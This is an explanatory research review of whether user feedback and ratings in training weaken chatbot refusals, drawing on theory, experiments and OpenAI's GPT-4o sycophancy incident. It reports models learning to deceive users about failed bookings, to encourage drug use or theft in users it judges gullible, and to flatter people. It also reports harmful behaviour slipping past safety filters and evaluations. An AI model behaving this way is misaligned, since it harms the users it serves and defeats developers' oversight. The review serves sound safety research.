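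Developers use both kinds of reference. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), alignment training almost always keeps the model close to its instruction-tuned version. But developers sometimes repeat preference training in several rounds, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a common method in which the model from one round typically becomes the reference for the next. If noisy votes have distorted that model, the distortion carries over and can grow. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) presents the choice of reference as a way to control how far training can move the model, since a fixed reference keeps it near its starting point, while an updated one limits the change in each round but lets the changes add up.

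These papers cover repeated rounds of training on one model. A company that builds its next release from a newly pretrained model largely resets the reference model, unless it trains the new model on the old one's replies.

### What theory says about retraining loops

The example is one case of a more general problem, in which a model's predictions change the data its developer uses to train the next version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. For instance, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its predictions would return the same model.

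They prove that repeated retraining converges quickly to a single stable model under three conditions. The training loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with curvature of at least some number γ. It must also be smooth, meaning its slope changes at a rate of at most L as the model or the data change. Finally, the data must react weakly enough to the model that a one-unit change in the model's parameters shifts the data by at most ε, where ε is smaller than γ/L.

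If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so each retrained model predicts the opposite of the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining converges under a different condition, namely that the training algorithm's average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero.

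Several of the assumptions that Perdomo and colleagues make do not hold for chatbots. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters. Users may also react abruptly, for example if news coverage of a small rule change sends thousands of people to a product in a week. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but who votes on a chatbot's answers depends on which versions came before. A model with 47 percent compliance gets different feedback if an earlier, stricter version has already driven away the users who wanted fewer refusals.

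The theory still helps explain why the fixed reference matters so much in the example. Perdomo and colleagues note that a penalty on large parameter values can make retraining settle when the loss alone would not. The penalty for moving away from a fixed reference has a similar effect, which is why compliance stops near 48 percent over the three rounds. An updated reference does not keep pulling the model back toward its starting point.

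Retraining can settle on a model that is stable but bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which it converges to the worst possible model, as measured on the data that model produces. Feedback loops also don't always amplify a model's own influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows for a simple prediction model that retraining can converge on the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even if that part is weak. For refusals, this would be the preferences people had before they used the chatbot. None of these results concerns votes on chatbot replies, so they show what can happen in a feedback loop but not which outcome to expect for refusals.

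### When dissatisfied users leave

The rule for who stays in the second round has a precedent in work on fairness. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a service whose users belong to several groups. The expected number of users from a group in the next round is

(current users) × (share who stay) + (new users),

and the share who stay falls as the model's errors for that group rise. The developer retrains each time to minimize the average error across the users it still has.

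Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a model that treats all groups equally can still be unstable under this rule. In their simplest example, half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the model must give everyone the same number. Zero is equally far from both, but if users leave quickly enough as the error grows, any small imbalance moves the model toward the larger group, and that drives out more of the smaller group. In one simulation, two groups began equal in size and accuracy, but after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared from the data.

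A single refusal policy that partly satisfies both cautious and permissiveness-seeking users could be unstable in the same way. The larger group would not necessarily get its way, because the outcome depends on the number of votes rather than the number of users, as in the example with heavy voters, where 200 people outvote 800.

But Hashimoto and colleagues assume that people stay or leave depending on the model's errors for their group. Many chatbot users stay because of price, habit or an employer's choice, and may never meet a refusal. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) can represent permissiveness-seeking users more closely. In its loan example, applicants stay if the lender approves them, whether or not approval was the right decision. Hashimoto and colleagues' model also lacks a reference model to limit how far retraining changes the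 chatbot, so it probably overstates how quickly a chatbot would drift.

### Several models competing for users

People who leave one chatbot can join another. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues prove that when users sort themselves among retrained services, each group almost always uses only one service in a stable outcome. A group can stay split among several services if they are equally good for it and each is already the best it could have, but a tiny change in what people want would upset that balance.

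For chatbots, this suggests that the market would split. Permissiveness-seeking users would gather at lenient products and their feedback would keep those products lenient, while stricter products would lose those users' votes against refusals. The groups in this theory can also be types of task, so one person could use different products for different tasks.

Dean and colleagues also prove that the users' total loss never rises as this sorting goes on, although the final arrangement can be much worse than the best one. This offers limited reassurance about refusals because the total leaves out harm to anyone else, such as the doctor whose signature a chatbot forges. The proofs also assume that the loss for each group is convex and that services simply adapt to their current users. A real company may loosen its rules to win new users, or keep them strict to protect its reputation.

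*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who sometimes follow a fixed preference for one service and otherwise pick the most accurate one. It proves that when the fixed preference decides at least half the time, a service can end up serving its own user base perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even though a model that serves everyone well exists. The service can't learn about people who never use it, and they have no reason to start. A lenient chatbot could get stuck this way if cautious users left early and stopped giving feedback.

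Narang and colleagues show that a service can escape this feedback loop by training partly on the answers of well-informed rivals. Chatbot developers already train on other models' outputs, so a lenient chatbot could learn to refuse from a strict rival. However, the proofs assume that each service learns the correct answer for every user it serves. A chatbot's developer learns only whether the user liked the reply, and people disagree about the correct answer to borderline requests.

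*Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* suggests a way refusals could weaken even if no user votes against them. In the paper's model, users choose services where they can get a "yes", and services that retrain only on their latest users can oscillate indefinitely. Suppose a strict chatbot drives away everyone who asks for forgeries. If the developer then trains only on recent logs, the data will contain no examples of refusing forgeries, and the next chatbot may comply more often, which brings those users back. In some versions of the paper's model, training on older data as well guarantees convergence.

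### Training directly on logged replies

A developer can also fine-tune a chatbot on replies from its own logs, without fitting a reward model. This can make the model refuse less if the developer keeps only the replies that users liked, and users like compliant replies more often than refusals. For example, if the model complied 20 percent of the time and compliant replies are three times as likely to be kept as refusals, 43 percent of the replies in the training data will comply. Training on every logged reply would mostly teach the model to do what it already does.

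A developer could select for compliance without intending to when choosing training data. Keeping only long conversations would remove some refusals, because users left after them. If the developer kept only the last reply in each conversation, the data would favor compliance whenever a user had retried until the chatbot complied.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze this kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each prompt. Users choose one they like to enlarge, and a public training dataset collects those picks. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each new model trains only on such picks, the average user-preference score rises each round until only the highest-scoring outputs remain.

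Applied to refusals, the formula is simple when users choose between two replies. Both comply with probability c², and exactly one complies with probability 2c(1 − c), in which case users pick it with probability P. The next model's compliance rate is therefore

c² + 2c(1 − c)P.

If the model starts at 20 percent compliance and P = 0.78, one round raises compliance to 29 percent, compared with 47 percent from training on the reward model. In both cases, compliance rises only if P exceeds one half. As users choose among more replies, the result approaches 47 percent.

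Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with very many replies to choose from, t rounds of this training have the same effect as one round of reward training with β = 1/t. Each round that starts from the last model weakens the original penalty a little more, which is why two rounds with an updated reference raised compliance to 76 percent in the earlier example. One round with half the penalty would have had almost the same effect.

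Adding original data limits the drift. If half of each round's training data came from the original model, which complied 20 percent of the time, compliance in the two-reply example would level off at 32 percent instead of climbing toward 100. Ferbach and colleagues also find, in a more general setting, that a fixed share of reference data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original, though the average score still rises above where it started.

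So far a and b have stayed fixed, but using a chatbot might change what people want from it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this by letting users' tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on users' picks, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. With enough reference data in each round, the system reaches the same end state wherever it started. They tested this on image generators and on GPT-2, an early language model, but did not study refusals. It is unclear how strongly chatbot users' tastes drift, and the Copilot users whom Hicke and Tomlinson followed barely changed their habits.

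The people who choose the data may not be sincere either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers a company that pays malicious users to pick bad outputs from a competitor's model. An organized group that wanted fewer refusals could use the same method. Its influence would depend more on its share of the picks than on its size.

### Spillover from harmless requests to harmful ones

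The most worrying route requires only votes on harmless requests. A reward model fitted to thousands of votes against refusing harmless jokes may learn to give refusals low scores in general, including refusals to help with forgery.

A second invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the chatbot complies with 1 percent of forgery requests, and the votes on jokes multiply its odds of complying with joke requests by 3.5, as in the case with heavy voters. If the whole effect carried over to forgeries, compliance with them would rise to about 3.5 percent. If a quarter of the effect carried over (measured on the logarithm of the odds), it would rise to 1.4 percent. In the first case the model would help with more than three times as many forgeries, though the increase in percentage points would be small compared with the one for jokes.

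There is good evidence that models treat harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous alike. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. By the end they refused over 20 percent of these. Lu and colleagues trace this to a heavy overlap between the training update that teaches a model to refuse a harmful request and the one that would teach it to refuse a similar-sounding harmless request. Because of the same overlap, training a model to comply with harmless requests could also make it more likely to comply with harmful ones.

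The wording of refusals may strengthen the link. *Refuse without Refusal* separates a refusal into the statement that the model won't help and the explanation why. Training on the statements leads to false refusals, while training only on the explanations reduces them with little loss of safety. Both good and bad refusals use stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", so a reward model that learned to penalize the phrase would give both lower scores.

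But Lu and colleagues' own results suggest that spillover is limited when the developer keeps teaching the right refusals. In one comparison, they kept the 1,000 refusals in the training data and added 250 helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. On one benchmark of such requests, the larger Qwen model's compliance rose from 34 to 53 percent, while the share of harmful requests it handled safely stayed at 95 percent. Across the three models, that share changed by between −2 and +5 percentage points. Compliance barely rose on most of the other benchmarks, though, so there was less added compliance that could spill over to harmful requests.

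Comparisons between finished models also show that refusing fewer harmless requests doesn't require helping with more harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful ones (r = −0.03). One Qwen model refused 0.8 percent of harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to 0.16 percent of harmful ones. A DeepSeek model refused fewer harmless requests (0.26 percent) but gave unsafe replies to nearly 30 percent of harmful ones. These models differ in many ways besides their refusal training, so the comparison can't show what would happen to a single model under pressure from its users.

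User feedback might also make a model generally more inclined to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), which could indirectly weaken its refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this effect is strong. An intervention during training cut one model's sycophancy by 62 percent but raised its refusals of harmful requests by only 2 percent. The experiment reduced sycophancy, so it doesn't show how an increase would affect refusals.

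A model can also learn to comply in one context while still refusing in another. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for answering disguised harmful requests and penalized it for answering plain ones. Compliance barely spread to the plain requests. Ordinary user feedback contains no such penalty unless the developer adds it, so compliance is most likely to spread where users' votes are the only training signal about refusals.

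## What happened in experiments that trained models on user feedback?

Most of these experiments can't show whether user feedback weakens refusals, because the researchers tested the trained models on helpfulness or engagement instead. Two experiments come closer to answering the question. In one, Meta trained its chatbot BlenderBot 3 partly on users' votes. The chatbot's replies stayed about as safe as before in most conversations but may have become less safe in the most hostile ones. In the other, which used simulated users, a model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the few users who rewarded it for doing so and behaved well with the rest.

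### Models trained on the public logs

Zheng and colleagues used the LMSYS log to train a chatbot called Upvote-7B. They selected 39,000 conversations with open models based on users' votes, then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B to imitate the replies. If users upvoted compliant replies more often than refusals, this selection would have favored compliance.

Zheng and colleagues tested Upvote-7B on exam questions (MMLU) and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that an AI judge grades out of 10. It scored 45.0 and 5.86. A sister model, trained on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, scored 47.7 and 6.03. Neither test measures how a model handles requests it might refuse. The researchers had also built a test from 50 jailbreak conversations, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules, but they published results only for six other models. To isolate the effect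 of the votes, they would have needed a model trained on randomly chosen conversations with the same open models.

Zhao and colleagues made WildLlama by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the WildChat conversations they had collected by mid-July 2023. They used no feedback, so the training data included replies whether or not users had liked them. WildLlama scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, slightly ahead of Vicuna (6.13) and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 (6.26), and did especially well on role-play and coding. The researchers did not report how often it refused.

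WildChat contains material that could loosen a model's refusals. When users pasted one of the seven best-known jailbreak prompts, classifiers flagged the reply in about half the cases. A model trained to imitate the raw log would learn from these jailbroken replies as well as from the refusals. Llama 2 without chat training may not have refused consistently, so WildLlama could have ended up stricter or looser than that base model.

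Liu and colleagues trained models on user feedback with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies marked good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same request. They counted replies that drew praise as good and replies that drew complaints as bad. The results were mixed. Vicuna-7B stayed near 6.1 on MT-Bench but fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24 on WildBench, a harder test made from real users' questions. Mistral-7B, which started much weaker, improved on MT-Bench from 3.1 to 3.9 with feedback from the LMSYS log and to 5.1 with feedback from WildChat.

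The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies that had drawn complaints, then trained the smaller models on the rewrites. When GPT-4o-mini was shown the complaint, the smaller models scored higher on MT-Bench in three of four comparisons but lower on WildBench in all four.

The two approaches could affect refusals very differently. KTO rewards responses that users praised, and Liu and colleagues had found that users often praise a model for complying with improper requests. With rewriting, whether the new response complies depends on GPT-4o-mini, so a user's complaint about a refusal may only teach the smaller model to word its refusal better. The benchmark scores don't show whether either happened, because a model could get worse at answering hard questions while becoming more willing to write a forgery.

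### BlenderBot 3 and its hostile users

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and mark a bad reply as nonsensical, off topic, inappropriate or bad for another reason. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues analyzed 227,637 of the conversations and trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

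A conversation counted as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations did. Many users in these conversations were insulting the chatbot or trying to provoke it, so they are not the same group as permissiveness-seeking users. Users gave a thumbs-up to 1.5 percent of replies in adversarial conversations and 2.6 percent in others. Adversarial conversations contained 29 percent of the chatbot's replies but only about 20 percent of the votes, so people who send many flagged messages don't always cast a disproportionately large share of votes.

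Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on different mixtures of data. They tested how well each model told good replies from bad ones, and safe messages from unsafe ones:

| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' votes, without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid workers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid workers' labels and filtered votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |
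| Paid workers' labels, votes and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Adding users' votes to the paid workers' labels made the reward model slightly better at recognizing good replies but almost 3 points worse at recognizing unsafe messages. The hypothesis predicts this kind of damage, but the drop is small and the researchers give no margin of error. Adding existing safety datasets raised the model's accuracy on unsafe messages above its original level.

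The researchers used the last of these reward models to label the logged replies as good or bad. They then trained a small version of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion parameters, to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. To measure safety before and after, they had each version continue conversations at four levels of hostility, and a classifier judged whether its replies were safe:

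| Version | Not hostile | Slightly hostile | More hostile | Most hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| After feedback training | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| After feedback training with added refusals | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Feedback training made almost no difference at the first three levels. In the most hostile conversations, unsafe replies rose from 35.8 to 40.2 percent. All the figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 test conversations per level, few enough that the rise could be due to chance.

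Safety didn't improve even though the reward model had learned from safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model also scored many qualities unrelated to safety, and because some of the replies it labeled good may have been unsafe.

The last row of the table comes from adding refusals to the training data. The researchers first taught the model a single stock reply for unsafe conversations that called the subject sensitive and suggested another. The model also gave this reply in ordinary conversations, and the share of its replies that the reward model rated favorably fell from 90.4 to 39.7 percent. The researchers fixed this by varying the wording to fit the topic and by training the model not to change the subject in safe conversations. That share returned to 90.4 percent, and almost all replies stayed safe.

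In this experiment, a developer's own examples of refusals easily outweighed any pressure from user feedback. But the experiment covered toxic conversation, not erotic fiction or forgeries, and it measured how safe the replies were. Xu and colleagues did not count how often the model refused after feedback training alone, and a chatbot can reply safely to an insult without refusing anything.

The researchers repeated the training three times for the full-size, 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x. Paid workers rated 94.4 percent of its replies as good, compared with 85.3 percent for the original, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent. This comparison used only conversations that a classifier labeled safe. The researchers had also discarded positive examples from users who sent unsafe messages. That was a sensible precaution, but it removed much of the feedback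 that might have weakened refusals, so the result can't show what effect that feedback would have had.

### When filtering out bad feedback fails

The method for discarding unreliable users came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They trained safety classifiers rather than chatbots, using labels from equal numbers of honest users, who correctly labeled messages as safe or unsafe, and simulated "trolls," who gave misleading labels.

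Their most successful filter starts by training models on part of the data and predicting the labels for the rest. It drops users who disagree with the predictions too often, and also drops individual labels that disagree. The table shows the final classifier's error rate with and without this filter, and with perfect removal of the misleading labels:

| Behavior of the trolls | No filter | Filter | Perfect removal |
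|---|---|---|---|
| Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Mark everything as safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter worked well against the first two groups but made results worse against the third. None of the methods that Ju and colleagues tried beat ordinary training against that group. They think one reason is that these trolls sent an unusually subtle kind of unsafe message that nobody else had labeled correctly, so the filter had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with.

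A user who asks a chatbot only for things that others refuse, and approves every compliant answer, would be difficult to filter out for the same reason. If nobody else asks for forged signatures, there are no other votes to compare with this user's. A filter that removes people for disagreeing with the majority could also make the opposite mistake and remove the romance writer, whose approval of her love scene is an honest opinion.

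Ju and colleagues used only about 200 training messages in each test, and half the users were trolls, a much larger share than most products would have. They also left open whether errors would grow or correct themselves if a model kept learning from its users over several rounds.

### Training for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Its researchers used users' behavior on the app as feedback. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, ask for a different reply, or give a high star rating.

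They did not retrain the chatbot itself. It wrote four candidate replies each time, and the reward model picked one to show the user. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none, and followed them for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
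| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are large enough that a company might want to train on such signals. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, but not safety or refusals. Their chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an early open model, that they had fine-tuned on novels, so it probably seldom refused requests even before the feedback training.

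With a stricter chatbot, picking among replies could have a large effect even if the model's weights never changed. Suppose a chatbot complies with a certain request 20 percent of the time, and the reward model always prefers compliance. The chance that at least one of four replies complies is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent.

The compliance rate that users experience would almost triple. Whether a reward model would learn this preference depends on which user behavior it predicts. A retry after a refusal would count against the refusal, but further messages from a persistent user could count in the refusal's favor.

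*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) provides evidence that a model's behavior depends on which feedback signal it is trained on. Training on signals based on conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages than the original model did, while training on the user's sentiment or reaction tended to produce fewer. Neither result is about refusals, but unfriendly messages are closer to edgy humor than anything measured in the Chai study. If the same pattern holds for refusals, two companies with similar users could push their models in opposite directions by measuring satisfaction differently.

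### Newer methods put an AI model between the user and the training data

More recent studies use people's complaints as instructions for writing better replies. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 longer WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. GPT-4 then summarized what each user seemed to want and wrote a new reply to match. Each new reply was paired with the one that had drawn the complaint, so that a model could learn to prefer the new one.

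Shi and colleagues recognized that some users want things a model shouldn't provide, such as explicit content. They therefore instructed GPT-4 to keep the new reply safe, and OpenAI's moderation tool removed some conversations. If a user complained about a refused love scene, the training pair might contain two refusals, one blunt and one tactful. Training on it would change how the model refuses but not how often. If the first refusal was a mistake, such as declining to explain how to "kill" a computer process, GPT-4 would probably answer the question, and training on the pair would teach the model to comply.

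The researchers also made versions of the dataset in which smaller models wrote both replies. From these, they discarded pairs whose new reply didn't match the user's preferences. A safe reply to someone who wanted explicit content could easily fail that check, so the filter may have removed examples of appropriate refusals.

Models trained on WildFeedback did better on general benchmarks and on held-out conversations, where GPT-4 compared replies using a checklist of the user's preferences. If a user wanted fewer refusals, that preference would be on the checklist, so the checklist comparison can't show whether a model answered better or refused less.

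Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also started from WildChat. They kept only the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 8B write new replies in place of ChatGPT's, so a complaint about ChatGPT's refusal could be paired with a different reply. About 27 percent of user messages repeated a request with feedback, while only 1.25 percent expressed praise.

The researchers trained the model in two ways. In the first, Llama rewrote an unsatisfactory reply based on the user's feedback, and the rewrite became the preferred reply. In the second, Llama wrote 64 replies to a request, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a training pair. In both methods, the model received a summary of the user's tastes from their earlier conversations. The researchers discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original and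 filtered out low-quality data.

The first method used simulated users who pointed out errors in math solutions, and it raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The second method won 77.9 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. These results concern reasoning and helpfulness, so they don't show how the training affected refusals.

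In both studies, an AI model writes the preferred reply, and an AI model usually makes the final decision on whether it is better. Users still influence which replies need improving and how, but a vote against a refusal no longer directly rewards the model for complying. With the summaries of users' tastes, a model could also learn to refuse some users less than others.

### Helpfulness data and harmlessness data

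Researchers at Anthropic had already shown that preferences for helpful replies can conflict with safety. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues paid workers to compare pairs of replies for two datasets. For the first, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse of the pair.

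A reward model trained only on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance on choices about harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. The helpfulness model tended to score the more harmful reply higher when someone was trying to provoke the chatbot, while the harmlessness model tended to score unhelpful answers to ordinary questions higher. Training on both sets of choices largely solved the problem, although too much emphasis on harmlessness made the chatbot evasive.

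The workers who chose helpful replies had no particular wish for a permissive chatbot, so ordinary judgments of helpfulness can create pressure against refusals if the model learns nothing from the data about when to refuse. However, these workers were paid and given instructions, and the developer deliberately collected a separate set of judgments about harm. Users' thumbs-up votes don't come with an equivalent set.

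### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users reward behavior that a model's safety training discourages. The researchers started with Meta's safety-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and used other AI models to play the users and rate its replies.

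The simulated conversations came in four types:

- Users described a temptation, such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence, and liked replies that encouraged it.
- Users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rated the chatbot more highly if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
- Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket or a table, and the booking failed without their knowledge.
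- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

In each round, the researchers collected conversations, selected those with the highest and lowest ratings, and trained the model on them with KTO. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users to take drugs or steal, and sometimes told them how. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful activities, and agreed with extreme political views. Behavior learned in one type of conversation often carried over to others. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

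At first, every simulated user gave feedback of this kind. The researchers then repeated the conversations about temptations with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice but a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, still rewarded encouragement. Each conversation began with background on the user. For gameable users, this background suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

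Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares. The model also didn't have to be told that these users were gullible, because other differences in their backgrounds worked equally well as cues.

### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety data into every round, including the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. Xu and colleagues got a much better result when they added refusals to BlenderBot's training. One possible reason is that the BlenderBot refusals came from the same kind of hostile conversation they later tested, while the general safety datasets contained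 few conversations like the ones where users rewarded harm in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

The researchers next had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one with written principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

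In conversations about temptations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on borderline cases that passed the filter. This result is more worrying for refusals because a developer that discards requests for forgeries but keeps borderline ones could see a similar effect, although the study did not test this.

Standard tests were also poor at detecting the change. Toxicity and sycophancy scores often barely changed, and when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the differences from the original model disappeared. Adding safety data improved some of these scores without making the model behave better in the conversations about temptations.

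### What this implies for a minority who reward compliance

Williams and colleagues scored models on harmful encouragement rather than refusals. Someone who says they are tempted to steal and asks for advice has not asked for anything forbidden, so a model could encourage them without complying with a request it would normally refuse. But users who rewarded that encouragement pushed against the model's safety training much as users do when they reward compliance with a forbidden request.

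The main lesson is that a minority of users can get more compliance without winning the overall vote if the model can recognize them. The predicted threshold for vote share assumes that the model complies at the same rate for everyone. With the same invented preferences as before, suppose permissiveness-seeking users now make up 2 percent of users and cast 2 percent of the votes. If the model can't tell them apart, its compliance rate on dark jokes falls from 20 to 10 percent for everyone. If it can tell them apart perfectly, it complies with 69 percent of their requests and 10 percent of everyone else's. The average is then 11 percent, so the model would appear to have become stricter in a test that measured only the average.

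Permissiveness-seeking users may be easy to recognize, because some paste in jailbreak prompts and others return to the same role-play for weeks. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has even more evidence to identify them. Williams and colleagues point out that users could train a model, deliberately or not, to behave harmfully only with people who match their profile.

The 2 percent figure may not apply directly to real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm consistently and trained the model until its ratings stopped improving. Real feedback is sparser and less consistent, and a small group might supply too few votes for the model to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that some of their situations were unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a few real users give feedback that rewards harm.

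Whether targeted compliance is bad depends on the request. If a model learned to write love scenes for adults who clearly want them and stayed reserved with everyone else, many people would consider that an improvement, provided it didn't mistake teenagers for adults. With forgeries, the users who reward compliance are the ones most likely to use the forged document, so a model that learned to recognize them would help the people it should refuse.

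## Have companies loosened refusals because of what users say and do?

At least one company, OpenAI, has. In March 2026, it cited user feedback when it released a ChatGPT model that refuses fewer harmless requests. But no company appears to have traced a drop in refusals to user ratings in its training data. The closest known case is an April 2025 update, in which ratings probably helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. On sexual content, OpenAI announced a change that many users wanted and then shelved it. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, so other companies may handle feedback differently.

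User feedback can loosen refusals in two ways. Developers can use it as a reward in training, or managers can respond to complaints and usage figures by changing the rules or asking for a new model that refuses less often.

### Ratings in training: the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

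OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind the April update. Several reward signals score each reply on criteria such as whether it is correct, safe, consistent with the company's rules and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

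One company, OpenAI, has therefore confirmed the link that outsiders find hardest to check, that user ratings entered training, and not only in this update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the things the company uses to teach models how to apply its rules.

An invented example shows how a new reward signal could affect refusals. Suppose a developer's safety signal scores a refusal to forge a signature 3 points above compliance, but a refusal to tell a dark joke only 0.5 points above. Users' ratings put both refusals 1.9 points below compliance, which is about the gap in Pasch's Chatbot Arena votes. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, refusing leads by

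(1 − w) × (lead on the safety signal) − w × 1.9.

When ratings make up 10 percent of the reward, the model earns more by refusing either request. At 30 percent, it earns more by telling the joke, but complying with the forgery request earns more only when ratings exceed 61 percent. Ratings should therefore loosen a model on borderline requests well before plainly harmful ones, unless loosening on one kind of request spills over to the other.

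The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence about refusals than about the effects of user ratings. OpenAI describes flattery and emotional validation but does not report a change in how often the model refused. The evidence about ratings is also limited. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI offers no comparison with a model given the same update without the ratings.

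Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. User feedback therefore affected the update by both routes, since ratings had also shaped the model's training.

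A company that didn't train on ratings could still loosen its models through such trials. If users preferred versions that refused less, and the company always released the users' favorite of several versions of each new model, compliance would rise with each release.

OpenAI would have been more likely to notice a model that was suddenly willing to forge signatures than one that flattered users, because it already had safety tests that could block a release, and these focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. The tests would have been less likely to catch a model that had become looser on borderline requests, where a compliant reply may not count as unsafe.

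After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might do little to protect refusals, because the romance writer could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that writes her explicit scenes.

### Complaints about unnecessary refusals

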